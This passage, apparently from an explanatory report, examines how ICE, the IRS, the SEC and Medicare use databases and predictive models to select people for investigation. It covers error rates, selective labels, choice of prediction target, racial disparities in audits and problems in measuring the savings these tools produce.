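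| Arrival and Departure Information System | Find possible visa overstays | Wrong more than 42% of the time when it identified an overstay, according to a 2017 inspection |

Many errors arose because records were not updated when a person's status changed. In 2012, a senior ICE official complained that the agency in charge of immigration benefits was not updating its databases, so ICE was placing holds on people who turned out to be citizens. He wrote that "these types of cases occur frequently".

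Some facts were missing altogether, because no national database lists US-born citizens or people who became citizens automatically as children when a parent was naturalized. In one case from the trial, a father became a citizen in October 2000, when his son was 16, and the son became one automatically the following February under a new law. ICE's databases still listed the son as a permanent resident, and ICE issued a detainer. Lifting it took two weeks and a second review.

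The District Court also had figures showing that ICE lifted 771 of the 12,797 detainers issued between May 2015 and February 2016, or 6%, because the person was a citizen or could not be deported for some other reason. In 42 of these cases, the records explicitly listed the person as a citizen. These figures also have a selective-labels problem, because they include only the mistakes that somebody caught.

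The court ruled that detainers based only on these databases violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable seizures. ICE's acting director called the decision "judicial overreach" that threatened public safety, according to PBS's *Acting ICE director criticizes court ruling barring use of flawed database* (2019).

In September 2020, the Ninth Circuit threw out the ban and told the lower court to reconsider. It found three errors. The trial judge had assessed the reliability of only six of the 16 databases he identified. He had treated databases as unreliable because they were built for other purposes. And he had not shown that the system as a whole regularly led to unjustified detainers, since one database might make up for gaps in another. The figures on lifted detainers also came from a time when ICE searched fewer databases. The appeals court did not declare the system reliable,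 and said the judge might still prove right.

The third objection matters most to anyone who combines records. If two databases are each wrong about 10% of people and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same person only 1% of the time. If one copies from the other, both can be wrong about the same 10% of people, and their agreement adds no evidence that the records are correct. The Central Index System gets its updates from other databases, so its errors are not fully independent of theirs. Searching more databases also could not reliably identify people who gained citizenship through a parent, because no database was designed to record them.

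No court resolved the question. The two sides settled in November 2024, and ICE admitted no wrongdoing. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) generally requires a reviewer independent of ICE to check the evidence for a detainer within 48 hours. In eight situations, ICE must also interview the person or read their paper file. One is when databases disagree about whether someone was born in the United States. Another is when someone became a permanent resident as a child and ICE can't rule out that a parent became a citizen, as in the case of the father and son. The settlement does not cover people who already have a deportation order or a pending deportation case.

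The settlement took effect in March 2025 and lasts five years. The National Immigrant Justice Center, which helped represent the plaintiffs, reported that as of November 2025, the ICE offices covered by the settlement could only ask jails for advance notice of a release. That suggests ICE had not set up the independent review it needs before it can ask jails to hold people in the cases covered.

### Random samples, corrected records and retraining

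The most direct remedy for selective labels is to examine some cases at random. Suppose the agency with 10,000 files also examines a random 200 of the 9,500 it skipped and finds four violations. The best estimate is that 2% of the skipped files, or 190, contain a violation. The sample is small, so the true number could easily be anywhere from about 50 to 480, but the agency can now rule out 950. It can also use the sample to compare models or try another prediction target. Researchers did this with nearly 72,000 random tax audits, according to Stanford HAI, a university research institute. Officials could also decide some random cases without seeing the score.

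With random selection, the agency investigates 196 people who have nothing wrong in their files. The same staff could probably have found many more violations by examining the next 200 files in the ranking. Random selection also doesn't correct biased judgments, since a strict manager is just as strict with a randomly chosen file. To correct them, an agency needs independent reviewers who don't know the original decision, like the experts who recoded injury reports, and it has to pay several people to judge each case.

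Correcting a record requires better evidence. The District Court noted that ICE could have paper files delivered by expedited mail without serious difficulty, and that its officers had routinely interviewed people before automation. Both take staff time, and ICE had automated the process partly to save that time. The original database also has to be corrected. If ICE cancels a detainer but the Central Index System still shows the wrong status, the person's next arrest can lead to another mistaken detainer. ICE officials complained that it was hard to get the agency that ran the index to change an entry.

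Retraining, or fitting the model again to newer cases, is the usual remedy for drift. After the hurricane, the benefits agency would have to investigate enough new claims to learn that a change of address no longer predicts much, and honest families would face extra scrutiny until then. The agency would also have to test the new model and choose a new threshold. Newer data can still have the same flaws as the old data. If the agency with two districts retrained its model every year on its own uncorrected findings, it would keep sending 60 inspectors to one district and 40 to the other.

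## How did the tax agency choose which returns to audit?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited random samples of taxpayers since the 1960s. It uses the results to build the score that ranks returns for audit, and researchers have used the same results to test how well such scores work.

The IRS can audit only a small share of returns. In fiscal year 1986, people filed about 102 million individual returns and the agency audited about 1.1 million, according to Hiniker's *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*. Hiniker, who worked at the agency, recalls that in 1960 its staff still picked returns by hand. The staff could not read every return, and their standards varied. Computers later applied the staff's criteria to every return but flagged far more than the IRS could audit. Ranking returns by the number of criteria they met helped, but it gave trivial warning signs as much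 weight as serious ones.

The IRS chose returns using a discriminant function, a formula that combines many facts about a return into one score. The statistician R. A. Fisher developed the method in the 1930s to sort cases into groups. The IRS began using it in 1969, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1999), and Hiniker dates its full adoption to 1971.

### Scoring a return with the discriminant function

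The labels came from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, in which auditors examined randomly chosen returns in depth. The first sample of individual returns covered those filed in 1964. Analysts divided the returns into classes, mainly by income and by whether the taxpayer had a business or farm, and built a separate formula for each class.

Within each class of returns, the IRS compared those whose audits had greatly increased the tax with those whose audits had changed it little or not at all, and left out the returns in between. At first it also left out people who had overpaid, because their returns had no distinctive pattern. Administrators later found this exclusion politically unacceptable, so the IRS redefined the groups by the size of the change in either direction and accepted some loss of accuracy.

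For each item on the return, the analysts divided the possible amounts into about ten ranges and calculated how much more common each range was among the high-change returns than among the others. Hiniker gives a hypothetical item for which a low amount is suspicious, as it might be for some kinds of income. The table shows four of the item's ranges.

| Amount reported | Share of high-change returns | Share of other returns | Ratio | Points |
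|---|---|---|---|---|
| $201–225 | 20% | 8% | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| $226–250 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $301–375 | 10% | 21% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| $451 or more | 1% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The points are the ratio multiplied by the item's weight, which is 2 in this example. If *r* is the ratio for an item and *w* is its weight, the score for the whole return is

score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ.

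The weights correct the main fault of counting criteria. Items that better separate the groups get larger weights, and the calculation adjusts for items that tend to rise and fall together, so the formula does not count the same warning sign twice. Analysts dropped the least useful items one at a time until 10 to 15 remained. They calculated the points in advance, so the computer only had to look them up and add them.

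Fisher's method sorts cases into groups, but the IRS used its scores to rank returns because high scores tended to go with large tax changes. The score is not a probability or an amount of money. Analysts made the ranking of the highest-scoring returns about 10–15% more accurate by discarding roughly the lower-scoring half of the sample and refitting the formula to the rest.

Before adopting the discriminant function, the IRS tested it on 13,000 returns that nobody had reviewed. Staff also picked returns from the same group by hand, and computers picked some with the two older methods. Auditors then examined all the selected returns, and the function was best at finding large tax changes.

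Experienced staff reviewed the top-scoring returns before any were audited. They accepted some as filed and marked the items that auditors should check on the others.

### How much better than chance?

In the late 1970s the IRS asked the National Bureau of Standards, a federal research laboratory, to assess its audit planning. *Resource Requirements and Allocations in IRS' Audit Division* (Hoffman, Joel and Pearl, 1979) reproduces an IRS comparison of the average change in tax per audited return under the score, random choice and perfect foresight.

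| Class of return | Share audited | Random choice | Discriminant function | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No business, low income | 1.3% | $36 | $230 | $745 |
| No business, medium income | 1.5% | $93 | $802 | $1,800 |
| No business, high income | 11.7% | $2,178 | $9,460 | $15,312 |
| Business, low income | 2.0% | $230 | $940 | $3,265 |
| Business, medium income | 2.4% | $345 | $2,755 | $5,512 |
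| Business, high income | 12.6% | $1,662 | $5,781 | $10,590 |

Audits of returns chosen using the score found 3.5 to 8.6 times as much per return as audits of randomly chosen returns, but only 29% to 62% of what perfect selection would have found.

The laboratory also compared the order of returns by score with their order by actual tax change. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. In the eight classes tested, the correlation ranged from 0.19 to 0.55. Among the top-scoring returns, which the IRS planned to audit, it was only 0.13 to 0.43. Correlations usually fall when the cases compared are similar, but the score was still a weak guide to which of those returns would have the largest tax changes. The IRS had earlier calculated much higher correlations, between 0.60 and 0.94, by first averaging the returns in groups, which hides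 most of the score's errors on individual returns.

No formula could have closed the whole gap, because two returns can look identical even when only one of the taxpayers has receipts to support their claims. But Hoffman and colleagues suspected that the method also contributed to the gap, and suggested that the IRS try regression, which would predict the size of the tax change directly.

The formula ranked returns only within a class, and officials decided how many audits each class would get. The IRS had once tested a single formula for all individual returns, and it selected mainly people with high incomes. Planners objected that these audits took longer and needed accountants who were in short supply. They also worried that other taxpayers would cheat more if they no longer expected an audit.

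GAO's 1999 report examined about 1.1 million face-to-face audits of returns that the IRS received from 1992 to 1994. The IRS had used the score to select 59% of them. The rest came from sources such as referrals by state tax agencies, projects on particular types of taxpayer and lists of questionable tax preparers.

About 26% of the audits selected by score ended with no change to the tax. The rate for other sources ranged from 15% for questionable preparers to 28% for a catch-all group that staff had picked by hand. Auditors recommended an average of $2,883 in additional tax for returns selected by score and $10,091 for referrals. However, the IRS collected an estimated 57% of the tax it recommended after score-selected audits, compared with 35% for the rest, a difference GAO could not explain.

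These figures are not a fair comparison of the score with the other sources. District offices were supposed to use another source only if they expected better results from it than from the score, so the referrals included some of the strongest leads. Reviewers had also removed unpromising returns from the score's list, so the 26% reflects their judgment as well as the formula's accuracy. GAO had no data on how much the audits deterred cheating or how much trouble they caused honest taxpayers.

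### Audits by mail and delayed refunds

The IRS uses a different system to select most of its audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). This credit for low- and middle-income workers averaged $2,122 in 2014. It is refundable, so people can receive it even if they owe no tax. According to Elzayn and colleagues, at least 40% of audits of individuals in recent years have involved EITC claims. They trace this emphasis to 1997, when House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement.

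The Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns for 2014. It applies rules and confidential risk scores to the tax return and other government records. For example, it can use state custody decisions and birth records to assess whether a taxpayer is entitled to claim a child. No examiner reviews the selection before the IRS opens an audit.

Almost all of these audits take place by mail, and about two-thirds start before the IRS has paid the refund. The agency asks for proof and generally refuses the credit if it gets no reply by the deadline. Mail audits cost little, but their results are poor labels for training a model. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of EITC mail audits in which up to 75% ended with a finding against the taxpayer because the person didn't answer, the letter couldn't be delivered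 or the reply was insufficient. A parent who never received the letter therefore gets the same label as someone who claimed a nonexistent child, and a model trained on these labels would partly learn to predict which taxpayers don't respond to mail.

The Return Review Program, the refund-fraud system described earlier, can also delay a refund without a formal audit. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported that in 2018, 63% of the returns flagged by identity theft filters and 81% of those flagged by filters for other refund fraud turned out to be legitimate. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how quickly the IRS can clear an honest taxpayer, because a few extra days is a nuisance, but a family that needs the money for rent may not be able to wait for months.

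### Predicting an error or predicting the dollars

The IRS can use the same audit results to predict either whether a return contains an error or how much tax is missing. The choice can reverse the order in which the agency ranks two taxpayers, even if its predictions are perfectly accurate.

| | Taxpayer A | Taxpayer B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| Chance of an error | 90% | 40% |
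| Tax owed if there is an error | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected tax found by an audit | $900 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $25 | $1,000 |
| Expected tax found per dollar spent | $36 | $20 |

If the IRS can audit only one of them, it should choose A to avoid bothering honest people, or B to recover the most tax, even though an audit of B will probably find nothing.

But the choice changes again if the limit is money instead of the number of audits. With $1,000, the IRS could audit B and expect to find $20,000, or send letters to 40 people like A and expect to find $36,000.

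Black and colleagues tested the effects of these choices on about 71,900 audits from 2010 to 2014. The audits came from the IRS's current research program and were random, which avoided the problem of selective labels. The researchers fitted models to three-quarters of the returns and tested them on the rest. They used each model to select the top 0.644% of taxpayers, or about 1.1 million audits, to match the average audit rate in those years.

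One model used linear discriminant analysis, the closest match to the IRS's traditional method. The others used a random forest and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers counted a return as having an error if it understated the tax by more than $200.

| Model | Prediction target | Tax found | Audits with no significant change | Cost of audits |
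|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis | Any error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Any error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Gradient boosting | Any error | $4.1 billion | 4.2% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Dollars owed | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| Gradient boosting | Dollars owed | $10.2 billion | 20.0% | $0.50 billion |
| Perfect foresight | Dollars owed | $29.4 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

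When the task was to predict whether a return contained any error, the random forest was much better than discriminant analysis at avoiding fruitless audits, but it found only half as much tax. Most of the returns it selected came from the lower-middle and middle of the income range, and none came from the top fifth. Yet the random audits showed that errors became more common as income rose, and that the largest were at the top. The researchers explain that errors on high-income returns are harder to predict. A flexible model can assign a near-certain probability of error to some returns with modest incomes, and a ranking by probability puts those returns first.

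Changing the random forest's target to dollars owed moved audits toward people with high incomes and more than tripled the tax it found. It also led to audits of many more people who had done little or nothing wrong. The no-change rate rose from 3.5% to 23.3%, which at 1.1 million audits is an increase from about 39,000 people to about 262,000.

The team also tried to fix the random forest by adding fairness rules without changing its target. One rule required people whose returns had errors to face the same chance of an audit at every income level. This cut the tax found from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion and still did not produce equal rates, because the training method applied the rule to the model's predictions for everyone, while the IRS can audit only the very top of the list. A simpler rule, that audit rates must never fall as income rises, reduced the tax found by only about $50 million,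 but the model selected only enough returns from the richest groups to comply.

Fairness between income groups also depended on the budget. An audit in the highest tenth of incomes could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When the researchers set a limit of $125 million and ranked returns by predicted gain per dollar spent, every model selected almost exclusively people with lower incomes. If the IRS instead ignored cost in its ranking and stopped when the money ran out, audits selected by the random forest that predicted dollars found $2.2 billion, while those selected by the one that predicted errors found $3.7 billion. The first model selected more expensive audits, so the budget covered fewer of them.

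However, auditing poorer people costs little partly because the IRS chooses to audit them by mail and to treat a failure to reply as an admission. If a calculation takes these costs as given, the people who are cheapest to audit will look like the best targets.

The study's main limit is that the researchers did not have the IRS's actual models. Their version of discriminant analysis generally chose more people as income rose, so the high audit rate at the bottom of the income scale in 2014 probably came from other parts of the system. Even research audits miss some evasion by the rich, so the models may have underestimated the gains from auditing them. The study measured the cost of audits to the government but not to taxpayers, and it did not estimate how much each approach would deter cheating.

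### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

Elzayn and colleagues used many of the same methods to study race. Using about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits, they estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

To estimate race, the researchers combined each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighborhood. The calculation starts with the share of people who are Black, about 12%, which gives odds of 0.12 to 0.88. If a person's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, their surname twice as common and their neighborhood four times as common, the odds become

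(0.12 / 0.88) × 3 × 2 × 4 = 3.3,

or a probability of about 77%. This treats the three clues as independent once race is known, which is not quite true. The team therefore checked the estimates against about 2.5 million taxpayers in North Carolina who could be matched to voter records, most of which list race, and found them reasonably accurate.

The researchers calculated the gap in two ways. The first method counts a taxpayer with a 77% probability of being Black as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. It gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a ratio of 2.9. This method tends to understate the gap because it mixes some of each group's audits into the other group's average. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black, and it gave the ratio of 4.7. It tends to overstate the gap because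 names and neighborhoods are also associated with income, which affects the chance of an audit. Both errors were in the expected direction in the North Carolina data, so the true ratio should lie between 2.9 and 4.7.

Most of the gap, 70–73%, came from different audit rates among people who claimed the EITC. About a fifth came from Black taxpayers being more likely to claim the credit. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Their audit rate was higher at every level of unpaid tax, so owing more does not fully explain the difference.

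The team used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit, while keeping the number of audits the same. The table shows rates by race calculated with the first, more cautious method.

| How returns were chosen | Audit rate for Black claimants | Audit rate for other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
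| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Perfect knowledge of total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Models that predicted overclaimed credits nearly reproduced the actual gap, while models that predicted total unpaid tax reversed it. The IRS's own models are confidential, but according to public documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who don't qualify for refundable credits. These findings are strong evidence that the choice of what to predict was an important cause of the gap.

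The two targets lead auditors to different kinds of error. A search for overclaimed credits mostly finds people who claimed a child they weren't entitled to claim. This was more common among Black claimants, perhaps partly because fewer of them were married and an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child, even when helping to support that child. Hiding income can leave more tax unpaid than overclaiming a credit, because a credit has a maximum value and hidden income does not. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they seemed poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

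The choice of target explains only part of the gap. Even if the agency had known exactly who overclaimed credits and by how much, the gap would have been 1.1 percentage points, compared with nearly 2 in reality. Missing data may explain some of the difference. Birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked information about the father, which could make a father's legitimate claim look suspicious.

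Changing the target would be expensive. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $369.70, against $23.09 for other EITC returns. If the agency kept the number of audits the same, their total cost would rise almost tenfold. The researchers estimate that the extra tax found would more than cover the increase, but the IRS would first need the money and trained auditors, or would have to audit fewer people.

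The study also doesn't show how a different target would affect cheating, or whether the IRS treats people differently once an audit has begun. It compares Black taxpayers with everyone else, so it can't reveal gaps between other groups. The 2014 result doesn't appear to be a fluke, since the team found similar gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

In September 2023, the IRS commissioner told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and some other credits. The IRS also said it would study whether it could check business deductions by mail, which would lower the cost of pursuing total unpaid tax.

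### Newer models, fewer auditors

The IRS still used the discriminant function in 2025, alongside newer models. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reviewed several of the newer models in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). These models learn from current returns instead of past audits, using unsupervised methods to look for unusual relationships between the items on a return.

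One model recommends up to three items to examine on an individual return, and the examiner can add or remove items. Employees used to make these selections. The IRS reassigned 14 employees from this task to audits and estimated that their work could add $26.1 million a year in tax assessments. This estimate doesn't measure the quality of the model's recommendations.

Another model would choose individual returns to audit. In a pilot, it produced more additional tax per hour of audit work, but more of the audits ended with no change to the return. Black and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they predicted dollar amounts. As of May 2025, the IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model.

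The IRS had already deployed models for midsize corporations and large partnerships. By April 2024 it had selected 82 partnership returns from tax year 2021 that its partnership model rated high-risk, but it had not finished auditing them, so it had no results for evaluating the model. It also had no specific data on the corporate model's results.

The IRS had tested some of its models on random samples or past audits before using them, but TIGTA found that it lacked an adequate process for checking whether deployed models worked better than the methods they replaced. TIGTA recommended that the IRS monitor the models for drift and use audit results to improve them. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. In January 2026, TIGTA still listed recommendations from the report as open.

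Relying on ordinary audit results would bring back the problem of selective labels. Random research audits avoid this problem, but the IRS has begun using AI to help choose those too. In 2024, GAO found that the documentation for these models was incomplete, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. That matters because analysts need to know how likely each return was to be selected before they can use the sample to estimate errors among all taxpayers.

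In March 2026, GAO reported that the IRS was also using a tool that chose research audits to choose ordinary audits in two other divisions. The IRS's internal inventory listed all three uses as a single entry. GAO argued that each use needed its own entry because the risks and benefits could differ, but IRS officials disagreed.

The agency's whole inventory contained 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in its first public list in August 2022. This comparison overstates the growth, because 43 of the uses had begun before the first list but were not included until later. The total includes chatbots and office tools. Only 43 uses dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation.

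The inventory also omitted several AI tools that investigators in the criminal division used, and more than a quarter of its entries lacked an explanation of how the tool was supposed to help the IRS. The agency had suspended its quality checks on the entries after losing staff. GAO made eight recommendations, including better checks and a plan to fill gaps in AI skills, and the IRS agreed to all of them.

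The research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff, between January and May 2025. One official said the IRS might not deploy a model for ranking returns because it might have nobody left to do the audits. Officials also warned that fewer audits would produce less training data, and that there might be too little to retrain models when a new tax law changed how people filed.

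## How did regulators and Medicare pick out suspected fraud?

The IRS can test its scores on random audits, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Medicare had no comparable sample for fraud when they built their tools. They had records of fraud already caught and a much larger set of data that might contain undetected fraud.

Engstrom and colleagues describe four of the SEC's tools as they stood in 2019.

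| Tool | Input | Method | Output | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRA | Company accounts, reduced to about 200 metrics | Random forest trained on past filings | Companies whose earnings look suspect | Enforcement staff |
| ARTEMIS | Trading records requested from brokers | Outlier detection without labels | Unusual trades by repeat traders | Insider trading investigators |
| ATLAS | The same kind of records, reduced to about six features | Boundary fitted to losing trades | Winning trades outside the boundary | Insider trading investigators |
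| Form ADV tool | Investment advisers' yearly disclosures | Topic model, then a random forest | High, medium or low priority | Staff who examine advisers |

### Screening company accounts

CIRA, the Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment, helps staff find companies that may be manipulating their reported profits. Accounting rules let a company count a sale before the customer pays. Accountants call the resulting gap between profit and cash "accruals", and managers have some discretion over its size. Suppose a company reports a $10 million profit but took in only $2 million more than it spent. Its accruals are $8 million. If similar companies usually have accruals of $3 million, the other $5 million may be the managers' doing, or it may come from a large order shipped in the last week of the year.

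The SEC's first version, the accounting quality model, relied on estimates of this kind. The press nicknamed it "Robocop", which SEC economists disliked because the model could not act on its own. In 2016 Scott Bauguess, the agency's deputy chief economist, said in *Has Big Data Made Us Lazy?* that CIRA had grown to more than 230 metrics, including tax treatments, financial ratios and signs that a company was smoothing its earnings from year to year. Staff could look them up on a dashboard.

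At that point CIRA used classical statistics. By 2019 it also included a random forest that predicted misconduct from indicators such as restated earnings and past enforcement actions. SEC staff told Engstrom and colleagues that the model helped them decide where to spend their time, but this is the staff's impression rather than a measured result.

### Looking for insider traders

The SEC set up a center in early 2011 to analyze trading data for signs of insider trading and other abuses, according to New England Biz Law Update (2018). Agency staff built ARTEMIS, a tool for finding people who repeatedly trade on secret information.

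The process starts with 8-Ks, the public forms on which companies must promptly report major unscheduled events, such as the departure of a chief executive. Software counts the words in each form, ignoring their order and trimming their endings, and a supervised model picks out events that may deserve investigation. An examiner reviews the results. If the examiner suspects insider trading, staff ask brokers for "bluesheets", records that show who traded the stock, when and at what price. Staff choose the stock and the period, which can go back no more than three years.

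ARTEMIS then compares the trades with the traders' own histories and with more than six billion records from earlier requests. An investor who normally holds index funds would stand out for making a big bet on a biotechnology company just before regulators approve its drug.

The SEC built ATLAS to find first-time insider traders, who may have no history of suspicious trades. Its features include how often the person trades the stock, how often they trade others, the size of the trade and how soon the announcement followed. Analysts fit a one-class support vector machine to trades that lost money, which draws a boundary around most of them, and then check which profitable trades fall outside it. The reasoning is that honest traders who profit are mostly lucky and should trade much like those who lose money, while someone with secret information rarely loses.

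This method needs no list of known offenders, but it still produces false positives. If analysts draw the boundary so that 5% of losing trades fall outside it, about 5% of honest winning trades should fall outside too. Among 10,000 winning trades, that is 500 even if nobody cheated. If 700 fall outside, that is about 200 more than expected, but analysts can't tell from the boundary which trades make up the excess. Some of the extra trades may also be honest, made by investors whose careful research led them to trade differently from the losers.

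### Reading investment advisers' disclosures

An early SEC experiment with text analysis showed how hard it is to search for a risk that nobody has thought of. After the 2008 financial crisis, staff counted how often companies' filings mentioned credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, which had helped spread the losses. Three banks mentioned them in 1998 and more than 100 companies had by 2004, but the big jump came in 2009, when the crisis was well under way. In *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* (2017), Bauguess points out that an earlier jump would have helped only if staff had known to count that phrase.

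The tool for Form ADV, the investment advisers' disclosure described earlier, gets around this with a topic model. The model treats each topic as a list of words with a probability for each, and each filing as a mixture of topics:

share of a word in a filing = sum over topics of (share of the filing on that topic × share of the word within that topic).

Suppose "commission" makes up 4% of the words in a topic about fees and 0.5% of those in a topic about lawsuits. In a filing that is 70% about fees and 30% about lawsuits, the word's expected share is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 0.5%, or 2.95%. The software works backward from the words in thousands of filings to find the topics, and the mix of topics in each filing, that fit those words best. Nobody has to name the topics in advance.

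Bauguess says the SEC also measured each filing's tone by counting financial words with negative connotations. The random forest that ranks the advisers uses the topics as features, along with information staff collected in interviews and site visits.

### Trading records chosen because of suspicion

ARTEMIS and ATLAS both depend on bluesheets, which staff requested only where they already suspected something. The database therefore covers a small fraction of all trading and reflects the staff's ideas about what insider trading looks like. If nobody suspected trades in a certain kind of company, neither tool had records of them.

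The bias also distorts what counts as unusual. Suppose one trader in 1,000 across the whole market buys ten times their normal amount just before an announcement. Staff look for that pattern when they request records, so the figure might be one in 20 among traders in the database. A new trader who does the same thing will look fairly ordinary compared with the others in the database, so the tool is less likely to flag them. If staff then use the tool's flags to decide which records to request next, they can create a feedback loop.

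Some of the records were also wrong. In 2016 the brokerage industry's own regulator fined Deutsche Bank's securities business $6 million for submitting thousands of bluesheets that misreported or omitted information on more than a million trades. The SEC fined Citigroup's securities business $7 million for 2,382 faulty submissions over 15 years. Engstrom and colleagues warn that such errors often go unnoticed for years, and that the SEC may be fitting models to the faulty records in the meantime.

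In 2016 the SEC approved a plan for a much fuller database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, to record every order, quote and trade in US stocks and options, an estimated 58 billion records a day. Analysts with access to it could compare a suspicious trader with the whole market. They still wouldn't know which traders had secret information, so reliable labels would remain scarce.

### Testing the tools on old cases

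Analysts back-test a tool by running it on old data and comparing its output with what investigators later found. ATLAS identified all or nearly all of the proven insider trading cases in its test. The models for investment advisers were five times better than random selection at finding language in filings that could merit a referral to enforcement, according to Bauguess.

The ATLAS result is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose 100 people trade on secret information and the SEC catches 20, all of whom bought heavily the day before an announcement. A model that looks for heavy last-minute buying will score 100% when tested on those 20. If the other 80 bought small amounts weeks earlier through relatives, the model will miss all of them, and its true success rate is 20%. ATLAS runs this risk because experts chose its features based on what they knew about insider trading, and they presumably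 learned much of that from cases where people were caught.

A test on proven cases also doesn't measure false positives, since a tool that flagged every trader in the country would find all the known offenders.

The result for advisers is more informative because it compares the tool with chance, but its meaning depends on the share of filings that merit a referral. If that share were 2%, about 10% of the filings picked by a tool five times better than random would merit one. Bauguess acknowledged that the models produced false alarms and that suspicious language often had an innocent explanation. The test also measured how well the tool's picks matched staff referrals, which could themselves be mistaken.

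In one regional office, SEC technologists worked with staff to check how often examinations confirmed the problems that the Form ADV tool flagged. This measures the tool's precision, but not what it missed. Engstrom and colleagues recommend that staff also investigate a random group of advisers or traders in the traditional way and compare the results with the tool's. The SEC had not done this by 2019.

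Compliance Week reports that the agency has since credited data analytics with providing the basis for three insider trading cases, and with a record penalty against a company that had used improper accounting to raise its quarterly earnings. The analytics were useful if investigators would otherwise have missed these cases but, like the earlier examples, the cases include only fraud that was found.

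### Medicare's Fraud Prevention System

For most of its history, Medicare paid claims first and tried to recover the money later if the claims proved fraudulent, an approach known as "pay and chase". The Small Business Jobs Act of 2010 required Medicare to use predictive modeling to stop improper payments earlier. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched the Fraud Prevention System in July 2011.

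The system mostly scores providers, such as clinics and equipment suppliers, rather than individual claims. GAO's *Medicare* (2026) explains that CMS has no authority to deny a claim based on data analytics alone. The system does deny some claims automatically, but only for breaking Medicare's payment rules. A high score produces a lead for one of five regional contractors. The contractor decides whether to investigate, and may then interview patients, visit the premises and read medical records. If it finds evidence of fraud, CMS can suspend the provider's payments or expel it from Medicare, and law enforcement may prosecute.

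The system and the contractors' own software still combine rules, outlier checks, network maps and predictive models. One rule catches providers who bill for more than 24 hours of care in a day. Some models detect sudden spikes in billing, and others check whether patients live implausibly far from the provider. Some models use machine learning to find unusual billing.

Medical experts help design the models because many anomalies are harmless, such as a billing spike at an honest clinic during a winter illness. But the predictive models have a problem of selective labels. A CMS official told Engstrom and colleagues in 2019 that the training data appeared to come from fraud that had led to a successful administrative action or a referral to law enforcement. Fraud that led to neither was probably left out or treated as normal billing.

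GAO found in 2017 that the system accounted for about 20% of CMS's fraud investigations in fiscal years 2015 and 2016. Contractors said it helped them sort leads faster, but CMS lacked the data to tell whether it sped up investigations as a whole, according to Route Fifty's *CMS fraud prevention system stops billions in improper payments* (2017). From 2022 to 2024, about 40% of the contractors' cases involved the system. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier one because it includes any case in which investigators used the system, even if the original tip came from elsewhere.

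### How much money did it save?

CMS said the system had identified or prevented $820 million in improper payments in its first three years, according to Health Data Management's *Analytics System Identifies $820M in Improper Medicare Payments*. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, certified savings for each of those years, including amounts that CMS had projected but not yet recovered.

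Measuring the system's savings was a problem from the start. In 2012 GAO recommended that CMS define measurable benefits and targets for the system. After the system's first year, CMS agreed to improve its savings estimates. Policy & Medicine's *CMS Working on Predictive Modeling System to Combat Fraud* (2013) reports that CMS was considering how to account for legitimate services and for denied claims that providers won back on appeal. Without such a correction, CMS could count money that Medicare owed to an honest doctor as savings. CMS later adopted further recommendations from the inspector general on how to calculate savings.

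The most recent figures cover fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and include every fraud case the contractors handled, even those that did not involve the Fraud Prevention System.

| Action | Estimated payments prevented, all cases | Cases linked to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Claims denied before payment | $159 million | Not tracked |
| Overpayments recovered | $652 million | $304 million |
| Payments suspended | $2,579 million | $1,073 million |
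| Providers expelled or deactivated | $7,962 million | $505 million |
| Referrals to law enforcement | $554 million | $176 million |
| Total | $11,906 million | $2,057 million |

About $7 billion of the total came from expulsions in 2024 that were not linked to the system. Most of that involved 15 suppliers that allegedly billed Medicare for more than $4 billion in urinary catheters that patients never received. CMS suspended payments to the suppliers and says it kept over 99% of the money from being paid out.

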